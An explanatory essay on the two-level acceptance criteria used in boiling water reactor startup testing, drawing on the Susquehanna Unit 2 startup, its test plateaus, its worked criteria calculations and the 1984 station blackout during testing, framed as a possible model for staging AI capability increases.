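# Level 1 and Level 2 acceptance criteria in nuclear startup tests, and their use for steps in AI autonomy and scale

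## How a new reactor is brought to full power in steps

Engineers judge tests of a newly built boiling water reactor against two grades of acceptance criteria, called Level 1 and Level 2. If a result misses a Level 1 criterion, operators hold the plant in a condition that earlier evidence indicates is safe until they have resolved the problem and repeated the test. If it misses a Level 2 criterion, engineers investigate, but testing may continue. The criteria are part of the startup test program, which takes months and runs from first fuel loading to sustained full power. During the program, the plant's owner raises power in steps and tests the plant at each one.

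AI developers also extend what their systems can do in stages and test between stages, so the reactor scheme could be a model for deciding which failed tests should stop the next stage. Judging whether it is a good model requires knowing something about what the reactor tests are for.

*Susquehanna Steam Electric Station Unit No. 2 Startup Report* (Sheranko, 1985) gives a dated log of the entire startup of Susquehanna Unit 2, in Pennsylvania. Crews began loading fuel on March 28, 1984, started the chain reaction on May 8 and brought the reactor to full power on September 28. The unit is a General Electric design with a rated heat output of 3,293 megawatts, which yields about 1,050 megawatts of electricity.

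### How a boiling water reactor makes power

When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it may split, releasing heat and two or three new neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Water flows up through the fuel and boils as it carries the heat away. It also slows the neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split another nucleus. The steam passes through separators and dryers at the top of the reactor vessel and goes straight to the turbine. A condenser then turns it back into water, which pumps return to the vessel. *Boiling Water Reactor (BWR) Systems*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), identifies the formation of steam inside the core as the main difference between this reactor and other types.

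Physicists describe the state of the chain reaction with a multiplication factor, *k*, which is the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation divided by the number lost to absorption and leakage in the generation before. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. At exactly 1, the reaction sustains itself and the reactor is critical. A reactor can be critical while making almost no heat or while running at full power.

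Operators change the power mainly with control rods and recirculation pumps. The control rods enter the core from below and absorb neutrons. The pumps set how fast water moves through the core. Faster flow sweeps out steam bubbles, and the denser water slows more neutrons, so power rises until extra boiling restores the balance. Operators usually use the pumps to adjust power between roughly 30% and 100% of the rated level.

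Heating the water weakens the chain reaction, because warmer water is less dense and slows fewer neutrons. According to the NRC's *General Electric Systems Technology Manual* (2011), each additional degree Fahrenheit typically lowers reactivity, the fractional departure of *k* from 1, by about one part in ten thousand. Steam bubbles also lower reactivity. This feedback usually steadies the reactor, but at high power and low flow, the bubbles respond to a change in power with a delay that can cause an oscillation.

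Engineers cannot test much of this before fuel is loaded, because the plant has no other heat source strong enough to drive the coolant and steam systems as the reactor will. The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.68, gives examples of tests that must come after fuel loading, including closing the main steam isolation valves against a high flow of steam and cutting off the turbine's entire electrical load at once.

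The Susquehanna log also records more ordinary problems. On May 28, as operators were shutting the reactor down for a repair, a valve that routes steam past the turbine began to move irregularly. Power jumped, the valve stuck open, and the operators scrammed the reactor, shutting it down at once by driving in the control rods. When workers took the valve apart, they found a chipping hammer between the disc and its seat. Other problems appeared only at higher power. In late August, during testing at 50% power, high water level in a moisture separator, a vessel that dries steam on its way through the turbine, twice shut the reactor down. High water level in the same separator shut it down again on September 30, two days after the plant first reached full power.

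### From the empty vessel to rated pressure

Sheranko divides the initial test program into five phases. Crews first inspect and test individual components, then run preoperational tests on whole systems before loading any fuel. The last three phases, which make up the startup test program, are fuel loading, heatup with low-power testing, and power ascension. Later designs keep nearly the same order. For example, GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *ESBWR Design Control Document Tier 2 Chapter 14 Initial Test Program* (2010) lists fuel loading, heatup at about 5% power, tests at low, middle and high power, and a final warranty run.

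Preoperational testing is the longest part. The NRC notes that past schedules typically allowed at least nine months for it and three for startup tests. Pumps and valves should run long enough for early failures from bad installation or faulty parts to happen before anyone depends on the equipment. Both the NRC and Sheranko state that startup tests must be ordered so that the safety of the plant never depends entirely on untested equipment.

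Enough fuel standing in water could become critical, so crews place neutron sources and detectors in the core and watch the count rate as they load fuel. While *k* is below 1, a source that adds 100 neutrons per generation produces a steady population of 100/(1 − *k*), which is 1,000 neutrons when *k* is 0.90 and 2,000 when it is 0.95. The inverse of the count rate falls toward zero as the core nears criticality, so plotting it lets the crew see criticality approaching well in advance. The NRC wants the procedure to include criteria for stopping the loading. Its suggestions include counts that differ from the prediction, a failed detector and loss of the voice link to the control room.

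The first delay at Susquehanna came on March 24, when workers placing the first neutron source noticed a small piece of plastic pinched under a fuel support. They removed the source, retrieved the plastic and sent a diver to check that the vessel was clean. Fuel loading began four days later, at 9:29 p.m., and the last bundle went in shortly after midnight on April 13.

Operators began the startup at 7:20 p.m. on May 8, and the reactor first went critical at 9:40. Under the NRC's guidance for this step, engineers should predict the rod position at which the reactor will go critical, so that they can notice any difference from the prediction. Operators should keep the rise slow enough that the neutron population takes at least about 30 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7, and they should set the automatic high-neutron shutdown to its lowest value.

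The crew then heated the reactor toward operating conditions of about 545°F and 1,005 pounds per square inch, stopping at 275°F and 450°F to inspect piping in the drywell, the concrete chamber around the reactor vessel. At 600 and 800 pounds per square inch, they timed how fast selected control rods shot into the core. The plant reached rated temperature and pressure on May 21. An undersized flow orifice in the high pressure coolant injection system, an emergency system whose pump runs on reactor steam, had delayed it by most of a week. A repair outage on the system that removes leftover heat after shutdown lasted from May 28 to June 10.

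Up to this point Pennsylvania Power and Light, the operator, held only a low-power license. The NRC issued the full-power license on June 27, and the next day the operators took the reactor to 10% power.

### Test plateaus and the power-flow map

A test plateau is a range of power and coolant flow in which crews must finish a set of tests before raising power further. The range has to cover flow as well as power because different combinations of rod position and pump speed can produce the same power, and the plant behaves differently in each. Engineers plot power and flow on a power-flow map, with core flow on the horizontal axis and thermal power on the vertical axis, both as percentages of their rated values.

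Rod lines on the map show how power changes when operators change the flow without moving the rods. Each line is named for the power it reaches at rated flow. On the 100% rod line, the plant makes 100% power at rated flow and considerably less with the pumps turned down. Sheranko defines six test conditions as regions of the map and groups them into plateaus. The results must be reviewed before power may rise above each plateau's maximum.

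| Test plateau | Where the plant operated | Review completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Vessel open, fuel loading | April 19, 1984 |
| H | Heatup to rated temperature and pressure | June 28, 1984 |
| 1 | About 5% to 20% power, pumps near minimum speed | July 6, 1984 |
| 2 | Between the 45% and 75% rod lines, low pump speed | August 8, 1984 |
| 3 | Between the same rod lines, 80% to 100% of rated flow | September 21, 1984 |
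| 4 | On the 100% rod line, up to full power | None recorded by January 1985 |

The plant moved across the map in a less orderly way than the numbering suggests. Plateau 4 contained three test conditions. Crews finished the one at low pump speed on September 25 and took the plant to full power on September 28. They did not run the natural circulation test until October 10. In that test the recirculation pumps are off, and water moves through the core because steam and hot water rise. This puts the reactor in the corner of the map with the most power for the least flow, where oscillations are most likely. The plant had therefore run at 100% power before anyone tested what may have been its least stable condition, which was at a much lower power. A higher position on the map does not always mean more risk, so any scheme that borrows the idea of plateaus has to decide what its axes measure.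 The map stays in use after startup, and NRC inspectors check that operators at running plants stay within its limits.

In many of the tests, the crew deliberately disturbed the plant. On July 5 they shut the reactor down and controlled it from outside the main control room. On July 26 they cut off the turbine generator and the outside electricity supply together, to see whether the emergency supply would take over. Misaligned switches caused a station blackout, a loss of the unit's alternating-current power, and the operators declared an "unusual event", the lowest class of emergency. They repeated the test successfully on August 7, and the review of Plateau 2 closed the next day. Later they tripped the turbine at 75% power, and on October 27 they closed all the main steam isolation valves at 100% power.

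By then the reactor had scrammed eleven times, six of them unplanned. The plant entered an outage that same day with 86% of the startup program complete. Several tests remained, including a sudden loss of electrical load at high power. The reactor had therefore reached full power before the program was finished.

Fission leaves radioactive products in the fuel, and they accumulate as the reactor produces energy. The NRC points out that design and construction faults are easier to correct while the amount of these products is small, which is another reason to raise power in steps.

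### Regulatory Guide 1.68 and the source of the two levels

Regulatory Guide 1.68 describes a test program that the NRC's staff will accept. A utility may propose another method if it can justify it, but regulations require a test plan in the safety analysis report that supports a license. Susquehanna followed Revision 2, from 1978. Revision 4, from June 2013, is still the latest in the NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)* list, which the agency last updated in February 2026. In a 2023 review, NRC staff found no problems with the guide's technical content but decided to revise it again, mainly to merge companion guides into it and update references to international standards.

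In the 2013 text, the NRC recommends major testing at about 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of full power. It also recommends hold points, which are planned stops where designated people must approve the results before power rises. For pressurized water reactors, one of the two common types, the hold points are at 25%, 50% and 75%. For boiling water reactors, the NRC lets the utility choose suitable points on the power-flow map. Before each step up, operators should reset the automatic shutdown for high neutron flux so that it triggers at no more than 20% beyond the power of the next level. They should also use the results so far to project the fuel's thermal margin at that level.

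Under the guidance, each written procedure should state the criteria for success or failure and allow for measurement error. Numerical criteria with tolerances are preferable where they make sense, and qualitative criteria are acceptable elsewhere. The organizations that designed the plant should help set the criteria. For tests during power ascension, engineers should compare the plant's response with a prediction based on realistic values, not the deliberately pessimistic ones they use to analyze accidents.

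This guidance on criteria, procedures and hold points does not sort criteria into two levels, with one class of failure that halts the program and another that lets it continue. The NRC does call for a "graded approach", in which the amount of testing depends on how important the equipment is to safety. If a preoperational test fails, the NRC expects remedial action, including a retest. It also expects the utility to justify, in the final startup report, accepting any equipment that departs from design predictions.

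The two levels seem to have come from General Electric instead. Sheranko reports that most of Susquehanna's startup criteria were based on General Electric's startup test specifications. Bechtel, the plant's architect and builder, supplied the criteria for most of the additional piping tests, and the rest came from the safety analysis report. The *ABWR Design Control Document/Tier 2*, which covers a later boiling water reactor, describes a similar arrangement, in which the reactor vendor gives the plant's owner test specifications with acceptance criteria for everything the vendor designed. Neither document identifies who first split the criteria into two levels, so their origin is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The levels look like a vendor's convention that the utility adopted in its own procedures, and a plant could follow Regulatory Guide 1.68 without them.

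## What the two levels mean and how their limits are set

Other General Electric plants used nearly the same convention. Philadelphia Electric Company's *Report of Initial Plant Startup* (1984) covers Limerick Unit 1, a reactor with the same rated heat output as Susquehanna Unit 2. Under the company's definition, the limit in a Level 1 criterion is usually a design value for a process variable, meaning a measurable quantity such as pressure, flow or temperature. During a hold after a Level 1 failure, the crew may continue any tests that are compatible with the hold.

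A Level 2 criterion describes how systems are expected to perform. If a test fails to meet it, the plans for operating and testing the plant do not necessarily change, but engineers investigate both the measurements and the analytical techniques used to make the predictions. Sheranko gives matching definitions for Susquehanna, and Martin (1985), in *Washington Nuclear Plant*, uses the same two levels for a reactor in Washington State.

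A criterion's level depends on where its limit came from, and the level determines the required response. Neither definition mentions danger, so the scheme works best when the design values are also the values with the most serious consequences, which is usually but not always the case. The definitions also leave much to judgment. Someone has to decide which hold condition is suitable, and the words "not necessarily" let managers stop testing after a Level 2 failure if they think they should.

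### What a Level 2 failure puts in doubt

When a result misses a Level 2 criterion, the fault may lie in the plant, the instruments or the calculation. Suppose a reactor goes critical with far fewer control rods withdrawn than predicted. Workers may have put fuel bundles in the wrong places. A sensor may be misreading the water temperature, which affects reactivity. Or the computer model of the core may be wrong. Each fault needs a different remedy, and an error in the model could also affect predictions for later tests.

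Some criteria mostly test calculations rather than the plant's own behavior. Susquehanna's process computer calculated how close the fuel was to its thermal limits, and engineers compared its results with those of a separate program called BUCLE. The Level 2 criterion was agreement within 2%, and the largest difference Sheranko lists is 1.17%. If the difference had been larger, the first things to check would have been the software and its input data.

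This helps explain why testing may continue after a Level 2 failure. If the prediction is wrong, more measurements may be the quickest way to find out. But continuing carries a risk, because engineers rely on the same kinds of prediction to decide whether the next increase in power is safe.

### Shutdown margin: a design limit and a prediction

The shutdown margin is the amount by which a reactor is below critical when every control rod is fully inserted except the strongest. It shows whether the reactor would stay shut down if that rod failed to go in. Engineers express the margin as a change in reactivity, written Δ*k*/*k*.

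Susquehanna's Level 1 criterion was a margin of at least 0.38% Δ*k*/*k*, which corresponds to a multiplication factor of about 0.996 or less. The limit applied to a core at 68°F, free of the neutron-absorbing fission product xenon, at the most reactive time in the fuel cycle. The Level 2 criterion was that the reactor should go critical within 1% Δ*k*/*k* of the rod pattern engineers had predicted.

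To find the margin, the crew withdrew rods in the planned sequence until the reactor was very slightly above critical and its neutron population was growing at a steady rate. Engineers then worked back from that state to the one with only the strongest rod out, using this formula:

margin = (*k*₁ − *k*₂) / (*k*₁ × *k*₂) + temperature correction − period correction

Here *k*₁ is the predicted multiplication factor for the rod pattern that the crew had reached, and *k*₂ is the predicted factor with only the strongest rod out. Their values were 0.99880 and 0.9705, so the reactivity difference between the two states was

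0.0283 / (0.99880 × 0.9705) = 0.029195.

The temperature correction was −0.002387. The water was at 111.4°F during the test, and cooling it to 68°F would make the core more reactive and reduce the margin. The period correction was 0.000341. It accounts for the reactor being slightly above critical, with a neutron population that grew by a factor of about 2.7 every 233 seconds. The result is

0.029195 − 0.002387 − 0.000341 = 0.026467,

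or 2.647% Δ*k*/*k*. General Electric had calculated that the margin would be smallest at the start of the first fuel cycle, so engineers needed no further correction for later changes in the fuel. The margin was about seven times the Level 1 limit.

For the Level 2 criterion, the crew counted notches, the small steps in which control rods move. The reactor went critical after they had withdrawn the rods a total of 2,290 notches. The band within 1% of the prediction ran from 1,488 to 2,568, so the result passed.

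The two criteria are not fully independent, because both values of *k* in the formula are predictions. An error that shifts both by the same amount nearly cancels out, but an error in the predicted strength of one rod would not. If the reactor had gone critical outside the Level 2 band, the same calculation could still have given a margin well above 0.38%, but that margin would have depended on a model that had just failed a check. Testing could have continued under the definitions, although the evidence for the Level 1 pass would have been weaker.

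### Pressure rise: a prediction and an allowance

When the turbine trips, valves cut off its steam supply within a fraction of a second. Bypass valves open to send steam to the condenser, but pressure in the reactor vessel still rises. Higher pressure collapses some of the steam bubbles in the core, which tends to increase power until the control rods stop the reaction.

For this test, engineers set both limits from one prediction. To meet the Level 2 criterion, the pressure rise in the first 30 seconds had to be no higher than the predicted value, and to meet the Level 1 criterion, no more than 25 pounds per square inch (psi) above it. A rise between the two limits would have led to an investigation but not a hold.

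| Susquehanna test | Level 2 limit: predicted rise | Level 1 limit: prediction plus 25 psi | Measured rise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Turbine trip at 74% power | 117.6 psi | 142.6 psi | 69 psi |
| Closing all main steam isolation valves at 100% power | 109.3 psi | 134.3 psi | 50 psi |

Engineers treated heat flux, the rate at which heat leaves the fuel, in the same way. Heat flux was not supposed to rise after the turbine trip under Level 2, and Level 1 allowed a rise of 2% of the rated value. The measured rise was zero. Sheranko does not explain the choice of 25 psi or 2%.

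The pressure criteria are one-sided, so a result far below the prediction passes. The measured pressure rises were 41% and 54% smaller than predicted. Sheranko takes the result of the isolation valve test as confirmation that the plant's safety analysis used conservative assumptions. This is reassuring about the strength of the vessel, but weak evidence that the model describes the plant well. When a prediction is this high, the plant can behave much worse than it did and still pass at Level 2. The criterion for first criticality was stricter in this respect, because it ruled out large errors in either direction.

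### Oscillations: divergence and the decay ratio

In many startup tests, the crew disturbs a control system and watches how it settles. At Susquehanna, the crew changed the pressure setting by 10 psi and the water level setting by 5 inches. The Level 1 criterion was that no related variable may diverge, meaning its swings must not keep growing. The usual Level 2 criterion was a decay ratio of at most 0.25, meaning each peak is at most a quarter as high as the one before.

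The decay ratio corresponds to a definite amount of damping if the system behaves like a weight on a spring with friction, which engineers call a second-order system. After a disturbance, its displacement at time *t* is

*x*(*t*) = *A* e^(−ζω*t*) cos(ω√(1 − ζ²) *t*),

where *A* sets the size of the swing, ω is the natural frequency and ζ is the damping ratio. Successive peaks are one full cycle apart, a time of 2π / (ω√(1 − ζ²)). Over that time the exponential term shrinks by a factor equal to the decay ratio:

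decay ratio = e^(−2πζ / √(1 − ζ²)).

Setting the decay ratio to 0.25 and taking logarithms gives

2πζ / √(1 − ζ²) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

Therefore ζ / √(1 − ζ²) is about 0.2206, and ζ is about 0.215. A system with no damping has a decay ratio of 1 and oscillates at constant amplitude; if the ratio is above 1, the oscillations grow. A real plant is more complex than this model, so 0.215 is a guide to what the limit means, not a measured property.

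The two limits are far apart. With a decay ratio of 0.25, a swing falls below 2% of its original height in three cycles. With a decay ratio of 0.8, it takes eighteen. The swing still dies out, so the system is stable and meets the Level 1 criterion, but it would probably need retuning.

Susquehanna applied the decay ratio limit to the pressure controls only above the lower end of the range in which the plant could automatically follow changes in electrical demand. For the test of the core's own stability, Sheranko gives no numerical limit, only the criterion that variables must not diverge. Crews ran that test with the pumps near minimum speed and again in natural circulation, where oscillations are most likely. They moved a control rod in by a few notches and changed the pressure. In natural circulation, the rod movement lowered the neutron flux near it by about 8.8%, and Sheranko describes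 the response as very well damped. An oscillation that took many cycles to fade would also have met the criterion, so a core that was stable by only a small margin could have passed.

### Pipe movement: an allowable value and an expected value

Pipes lengthen as they heat up, and a pipe that cannot move freely comes under stress. Engineers calculated an expected movement and a larger allowable movement for each monitored point on Susquehanna's recirculation piping and the main steam piping near the reactor. Movement beyond the expected value failed Level 2, and movement beyond the allowable value failed Level 1. They set the vibration limits for these pipes the same way.

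The pipe supports had a similar pair of criteria. Under Level 2, each spring hanger had to stay between its settings for a cold and a hot pipe. Under Level 1, no hanger was allowed to reach the bottom of its travel or stretch its spring fully. A hanger that failed only Level 2 still had room to move, so engineers had a chance to correct it before it restrained the pipe.

Some pairs combine a one-sided Level 1 limit with a two-sided Level 2 range. At Susquehanna, the Level 1 criterion required a control rod to take at least 40 seconds to withdraw over its full 12-foot stroke, because a rod that comes out too quickly adds reactivity too quickly. The Level 2 criterion was 40 to 60 seconds for both insertion and withdrawal. A rod that withdrew in 35 seconds would have failed at both levels, while one that took 65 seconds would have failed only at Level 2. At the Washington plant, Level 1 required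 the monitors of average reactor power to read no lower than the actual power, since a low reading could delay an automatic shutdown. Under Level 2, Martin also gives a tolerance of 7% of rated power in either direction.

### Limits from the license, the safety analysis and the automatic shutdown

Some Level 1 limits, such as Susquehanna's limits on how hard the fuel could be run, come directly from the technical specifications, which are the operating limits in the plant's license. Other Level 1 limits are tighter than the license requires, so a Level 1 failure is not always a breach of the license. For example, Susquehanna's high pressure emergency cooling pump had to reach full flow within 25 seconds in its startup test, while the technical specifications allowed 30.

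Limits also come from assumptions in the accident analysis. Susquehanna's analysts had assumed a maximum rate at which the feedwater pumps could send water to the reactor. If the real pumps could deliver more, the analysis might not cover the worst case. The Level 1 limit was 18.15 million pounds of water an hour, and engineers calculated a flow of 15.92 million from their measurements. Limerick's safety analysis report, *LGS FSAR* (1982), records that the plant's staff added criteria of this type in response to a question about whether valve capacities were consistent with the accident analysis. They added a criterion for the capacity of the steam relief valves, and a measurement of the turbine bypass valves with its own criterion.

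Engineers based several Level 2 limits on the distance to an automatic shutdown. When the crew closed a single main steam isolation valve, for example, pressure had to stay at least 10 psi below the shutdown setting, and neutron flux at least 7.5% below its own. Steam flow in the other lines had to stay at least 10% below the setting that would close all the valves. At 89% power the steam flow margin was 9.6%, just short of the limit. Engineers used the limits and the measured margins to calculate that operators should test a single valve at no more than 88% power. Sheranko lists no Level 1 limits on these margins, presumably because the automatic system would act if they reached zero.

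In the test of the steam relief valves, crews opened the valves one at a time and compared the effect of each with the average for the set. Under Level 2, the drop in the generator's output could not fall short of the average by more than a small tolerance. This comparison can reveal a blockage in one valve without a predicted value, but it would miss a fault that all the valves shared, since the fault would lower the average as well.

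### Why engineers recalculate predictions for the actual test

Tests rarely take place under exactly the planned conditions. At Limerick, Philadelphia Electric closed all the main steam isolation valves at about 92% power, although the safety analysis report called for about 100%. A reactor at lower power makes less steam, so closing the valves should produce a smaller pressure rise. Comparing that rise with a prediction for full power would make the test too easy to pass.

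For Susquehanna's turbine trip, the predicted pressure rise had to reflect the actual starting power and vessel pressure, how fast the control rods went in, and the delay between the valves starting to close and the rods starting to move. If the rods went in faster than the original calculation assumed, the pressure would rise less, which could hide an error in another part of the model. Engineers also used nuclear data for fresh fuel, because the fuel's behavior changes as it burns.

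The feedwater test shows why the Level 1 criteria called for a prediction from the measured temperature change and power level. Steam from the turbine normally warms the water returning to the reactor. The crew cut off the steam to three heaters at 82% power, and the water temperature fell by about 34°F. The colder water increased the chain reaction, and heat flux rose by about 6%. The criteria allowed the temperature to fall by up to 100°F and the rise in heat flux to exceed its prediction by up to 2%. A prediction for a 100°F drop would have allowed a much larger rise and made the comparison nearly useless.

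For a limit calculated from test data, engineers fix the rule in advance, including the model, the list of inputs and the size of any allowance. They calculate the number once they have the inputs. This protects against adjusting the limit to suit the result, provided that nobody changes the model after seeing the outcome, but a bad measurement of an input would still distort the limit. The *ABWR Design Control Document/Tier 2* similarly requires the vendor's test specifications for General Electric's later reactor to include any methods needed to reconcile results from tests not run at representative design conditions.

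### Tests with only one level, or none

Many tests do not have a pair of criteria. The table gives examples from Sheranko and Martin.

| Test | Plant | Level 1 criterion | Level 2 criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown from outside the control room | Susquehanna | None | The crew can shut down, control and cool the reactor |
| Calibration of local power detectors | Susquehanna and Washington | None | Readings within 10% of calculated values |
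| Water chemistry | Washington | License, fuel warranty and water quality limits | None |
| Radiation measurements | Washington | Federal radiation protection rules | None |
| Control rod sequence, during the rise to about 45% power | Washington | None | None |

Martin notes that operators can bypass many of the local detectors without causing problems for the computer's calculation of power across the core, so one bad detector is a poor reason to hold the plant. In the control rod test, engineers recorded power, steam flow and other values as they withdrew the rods, and then judged the performance satisfactory. The test collected useful data but had no written criterion for failure.

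The lack of a Level 1 criterion is harder to explain for the test of shutdown from outside the control room. Susquehanna ran this test with the minimum shift crew, who shut the reactor down from 19% power before they left the control room. To pass, they had to use a remote panel to bring the pressure below 98 psi and start normal shutdown cooling. In a separate test, operators showed they could trigger the shutdown by opening electrical breakers elsewhere in the plant. Sheranko gives no reason for the missing criterion. One likely reason is that the test checks whether people can carry out a procedure, and there is no design value for a process variable to compare with the result. A failure would also have posed little immediate danger, since the crew could have gone back to the control room.

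Even so, the ability matters a great deal if fire or smoke ever forces the crew out. Under the definitions, failing this test would not have required a hold, but water that missed a fuel warranty limit would have. The levels determine how the test program responds and do not rank systems by their importance to safety, so managers have to use judgment where that response seems too weak.

Plants also divided requirements between the two levels differently. A reactor needs several sets of neutron instruments because no single set covers the whole range from startup to full power, and their ranges must overlap so that operators don't lose track of the reactor's power. Susquehanna had a Level 1 criterion that the intermediate and average power monitors overlap by at least half a decade, a factor of about three. Washington required a full decade, a factor of ten, but only under Level 2. Its Level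 1 criterion was that the average power monitors give a usable reading before the intermediate ones reach the point at which they block further rod withdrawal. An overlap of a factor of five would meet Susquehanna's Level 1 criterion but fail Washington's Level 2 criterion.

### Criteria too vague to judge

Sorting failures into levels is useful only if people can tell when a test has failed. When NRC staff reviewed draft test descriptions for the ABWR, they objected that several criteria used imprecise terms, including "specified tolerances", "applicable intervals" and "function properly". They asked General Electric to give the basis for judging each result, such as a technical specification, an assumption in the safety analysis or an industry code. They also pointed out that "should" did not commit a future plant owner to anything, and suggested "will" or "must". General Electric agreed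 to review the wording.

Older programs had some of the same weaknesses. At Susquehanna, one Level 1 criterion was that there "should be a positive indication of steam discharge" when operators opened a relief valve. Limerick's staff added a criterion that relief valve capacity "compares favorably" with the value in the accident analysis. An engineer could probably apply either criterion sensibly, but two engineers might disagree about a borderline result.

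General Electric had a practical reason to leave out some of the numbers. The ABWR was a standard design, and its future owners would choose some of the equipment and write the detailed procedures. According to text that Fox (1993) sent to the NRC for General Electric, those procedures would contain the specific criteria for each preoperational test, and the NRC would receive them about 60 days before their use. Under the design control document, the same arrangement applies to preoperational tests, and the NRC receives the startup procedures about 60 days before fuel loading. But reviewers of the design cannot check numbers that do not exist yet. By the time the numbers arrive, the plant is nearly ready to load fuel, and a dispute over a limit could delay the plant.

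The NRC can catch a vague criterion at two points. Under NRC review guidance, staff examine the specific criteria for each test to establish that the test will verify that the equipment works adequately. Later, NRC inspectors of ABWR startup tests check that each procedure clearly identifies its criteria and requires comparing the results with them. For critical variables, the procedure must also give the source of the limit, such as the safety analysis report or the technical specifications. This lets an engineer resolving a failure find out what the limit was meant to protect.

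## What happens after a Level 1 failure

Putting a Level 1 hold into practice at Susquehanna involved several groups of people and left them some important choices.

### From the missed limit to the repeated test

Someone on shift has to notice the failure first, because a hold does little good if it starts a week later, after an office review. Each startup test had a test director, who briefed the crew and kept the test to its procedure. According to Sheranko, the test director also had to verify that the results met every Level 1 criterion. Most test directors came from five-person teams, each attached to one crew of operators. One member of each team was the single point of contact with the operators' shift supervisor, so the team could report a failure directly to the person in charge of the reactor.

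After a Level 1 failure, the plant goes into a hold condition, and the startup staff write a test exception. At Susquehanna, the utility's engineering department supplied the technical resolution for every exception, and plant committees reviewed it.

The remedy depends on the cause. Engineers may order a repair, change a setting, rewrite a procedure or show by analysis that the plant is acceptable as it is. The crew then repeats the tests that the failure or the remedy affects. These can include tests the plant already passed, since a pump's earlier results may not hold once it has new parts.

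An exception can count as "resolved" before it is fixed. The NRC's *Report No. 50-388/84-31* (1984), on inspections at Susquehanna that July and August, defines an open exception as one that has a resolution but still needs work to complete it. Staff had to resolve every exception before the review at the end of each test plateau, but they could finish the work later. The Level 1 hold also lasted until "resolution". If the word means the same thing there, an approved repair plan could end a hold before anyone started the repair. Sheranko does not define the word precisely enough to tell.

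### Whether to stay, lower power or shut down

Staying at the current power makes sense only if it is safe to do so. Suppose a test showed part of a fuel rod producing more heat than Susquehanna's Level 1 limit of 13.4 kilowatts per foot. Holding at the same power would prolong the problem, so operators would lower the power. If an emergency pump starts too slowly, lowering the power reduces the heat the pump might have to handle in an accident, though it won't make the pump start faster. In either case, a plateau that the plant has already passed is a natural place to wait.

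The crew cannot always choose what happens next, because some tests end with a reactor scram whether they pass or fail, and the technical specifications sometimes set a deadline for fixing a problem. On May 21, 1984, a valve in Susquehanna's residual heat removal system gave a dual position indication, which put the plant under a seven-day limit. The repair outage on that system began on May 28, but nothing in the log links the outage to a failed startup test.

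Sheranko does not list the tests that were compatible with a hold and so could continue. A reasonable choice would be a test that needs no increase in power and is unlikely to depend on the equipment in doubt.

### The blackout of July 26, 1984

Susquehanna Unit 2's most serious Level 1 failure happened in the test that cut off the turbine generator and the outside electricity supply together. Four safety buses distribute electricity to the emergency equipment. If the usual supplies fail, diesel generators should start and feed the buses. The Level 1 criteria required the diesels and the other safety systems to work without manual help.

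The utility carried out 20 reviews, briefings and analyses before the test, but inspectors traced the failure to a simple mistake during the preparations (NRC, *Report No. 50-388/84-34*, 1984).

Unit 1's transformer could also feed the four buses, so an operator and a test engineer went to disconnect the breakers linking it to them. The usual practice was to switch off a breaker's control power first. Most breaker cabinets had one switch for this, but these had two. The operator asked the control room whether to remove "DC control power", was told yes, and opened the switch labeled "DC CONTROL". That switch fed the control circuits for the whole bus, and the one for the breaker had a different label. The test engineer was there as an independent check but confirmed the wrong switch, and they made the same mistake at all four buses.

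The two workers finished at about 1:05 a.m. From then on, if a bus lost power, its diesel would not start, and nobody could start the low-pressure emergency cooling pumps, either from the control room or at the equipment. No alarm sounded. Some lamps on the cabinets had gone out, but neither of them knew what that meant. The reactor ran in this condition for about 32 minutes.

According to the NRC's *Loss of All AC Power* (1984), an early notice of the event, the test began at 1:37 a.m. with the reactor at 30% power. The reactor scrammed as planned, but none of the diesels started. Operators tried to start them from the control room. Two tripped on high voltage, an operator stopped the third because its frequency was swinging, and the fourth ran but operators could not connect it to its bus. Eleven minutes into the blackout, operators reconnected the first of the four breakers and closed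 its control switch, which restored power to its bus. They restored power to the other three buses within seven more minutes.

The immediate danger was probably modest. Two steam-driven pumps did not depend on the dead buses, and in the utility's simulation of the test, the water took about 22 minutes to fall to the level at which the smaller one starts. But without the low-pressure pumps, a broken pipe would have been much harder to handle. Many instruments also lost power, and for low water levels the control room relied on someone reading a local gauge and reporting by telephone.

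The diesels failed to start because of the test preparations, not because of a fault in the machines, but the same mistake could have happened during routine maintenance, with no test crew standing by. The inspectors also found that operators did not know how to reset a tripped diesel and had no formal training in using one to power a dead bus from the control room. Anyone who dismissed the failure as a spoiled test would have missed these weaknesses.

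On the day of the blackout, the NRC negotiated a letter on corrective action. The next day, it ordered the unit to stay shut down until the utility had finished its investigation and the NRC had agreed to a restart. The utility relabeled the switches, trained its staff and reviewed its procedures, and the NRC allowed the restart on July 31.

Operators had to restart the reactor before the plant had met the failed criterion, because the test starts from about 30% power. They did so on August 1. On August 4 and 5, crews tested the smaller steam-driven pump, part of the reactor core isolation cooling system, with the reactor at about 40% power for at least one of the tests. This work fits the description "compatible with a hold" well, although neither Sheranko nor the NRC calls it that. The plant stayed within its current plateau, and the tests gave the crew more evidence about a pump they might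 need when they repeated the failed test.

The crew tried again at 5:03 a.m. on August 7 with a revised procedure. This time, separate operators disconnected the breakers, and independent checkers verified their work. The inspectors saw one diesel take up its load within 10 seconds and found no problems with the other three. The plant met all the Level 1 criteria. On August 8, plant committees reviewed the plateau and carried 20 or more open exceptions into the next one. The reactor first reached 50% power on August 10.

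### An injection pump that was 1.3 seconds late

The high pressure coolant injection system, which has the larger of the two steam-driven pumps, failed by a much smaller margin in late September. After an automatic start, it took 26.3 seconds to reach a flow of 5,000 gallons a minute, which exceeded the Level 1 limit of 25 seconds but was within the technical specification limit of 30.

The pump had passed all five earlier runs. NRC inspectors recorded the times of three of them, including two in *Report No. 50-388/84-38* (1984). The table combines these times with the dates and the final result from Sheranko.

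| Date in 1984 | Conditions | Time to rated flow |
|---|---|---:|
| July 7 | Reactor at about 160 psi, water sent to a storage tank | About 15 seconds |
| September 3 | Reactor at about 159 psi, water sent to a storage tank | About 17 seconds |
| September 20 | Rated pressure, water sent to the reactor | About 19 seconds |
| September 25 or 27 | Rated pressure, water sent to the reactor, turbine cold | 26.3 seconds |

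The times increased, but this is weak evidence that the pump was wearing out. Only the first two runs were under similar conditions, and the crew seems to have retuned the pump's controller between them to correct a Level 2 failure. The last run was the only one listed as a start with a cold turbine, which is how the pump would start in many real emergencies. The procedure required two successful cold starts in a row, so one good result after the failure would not have been enough.

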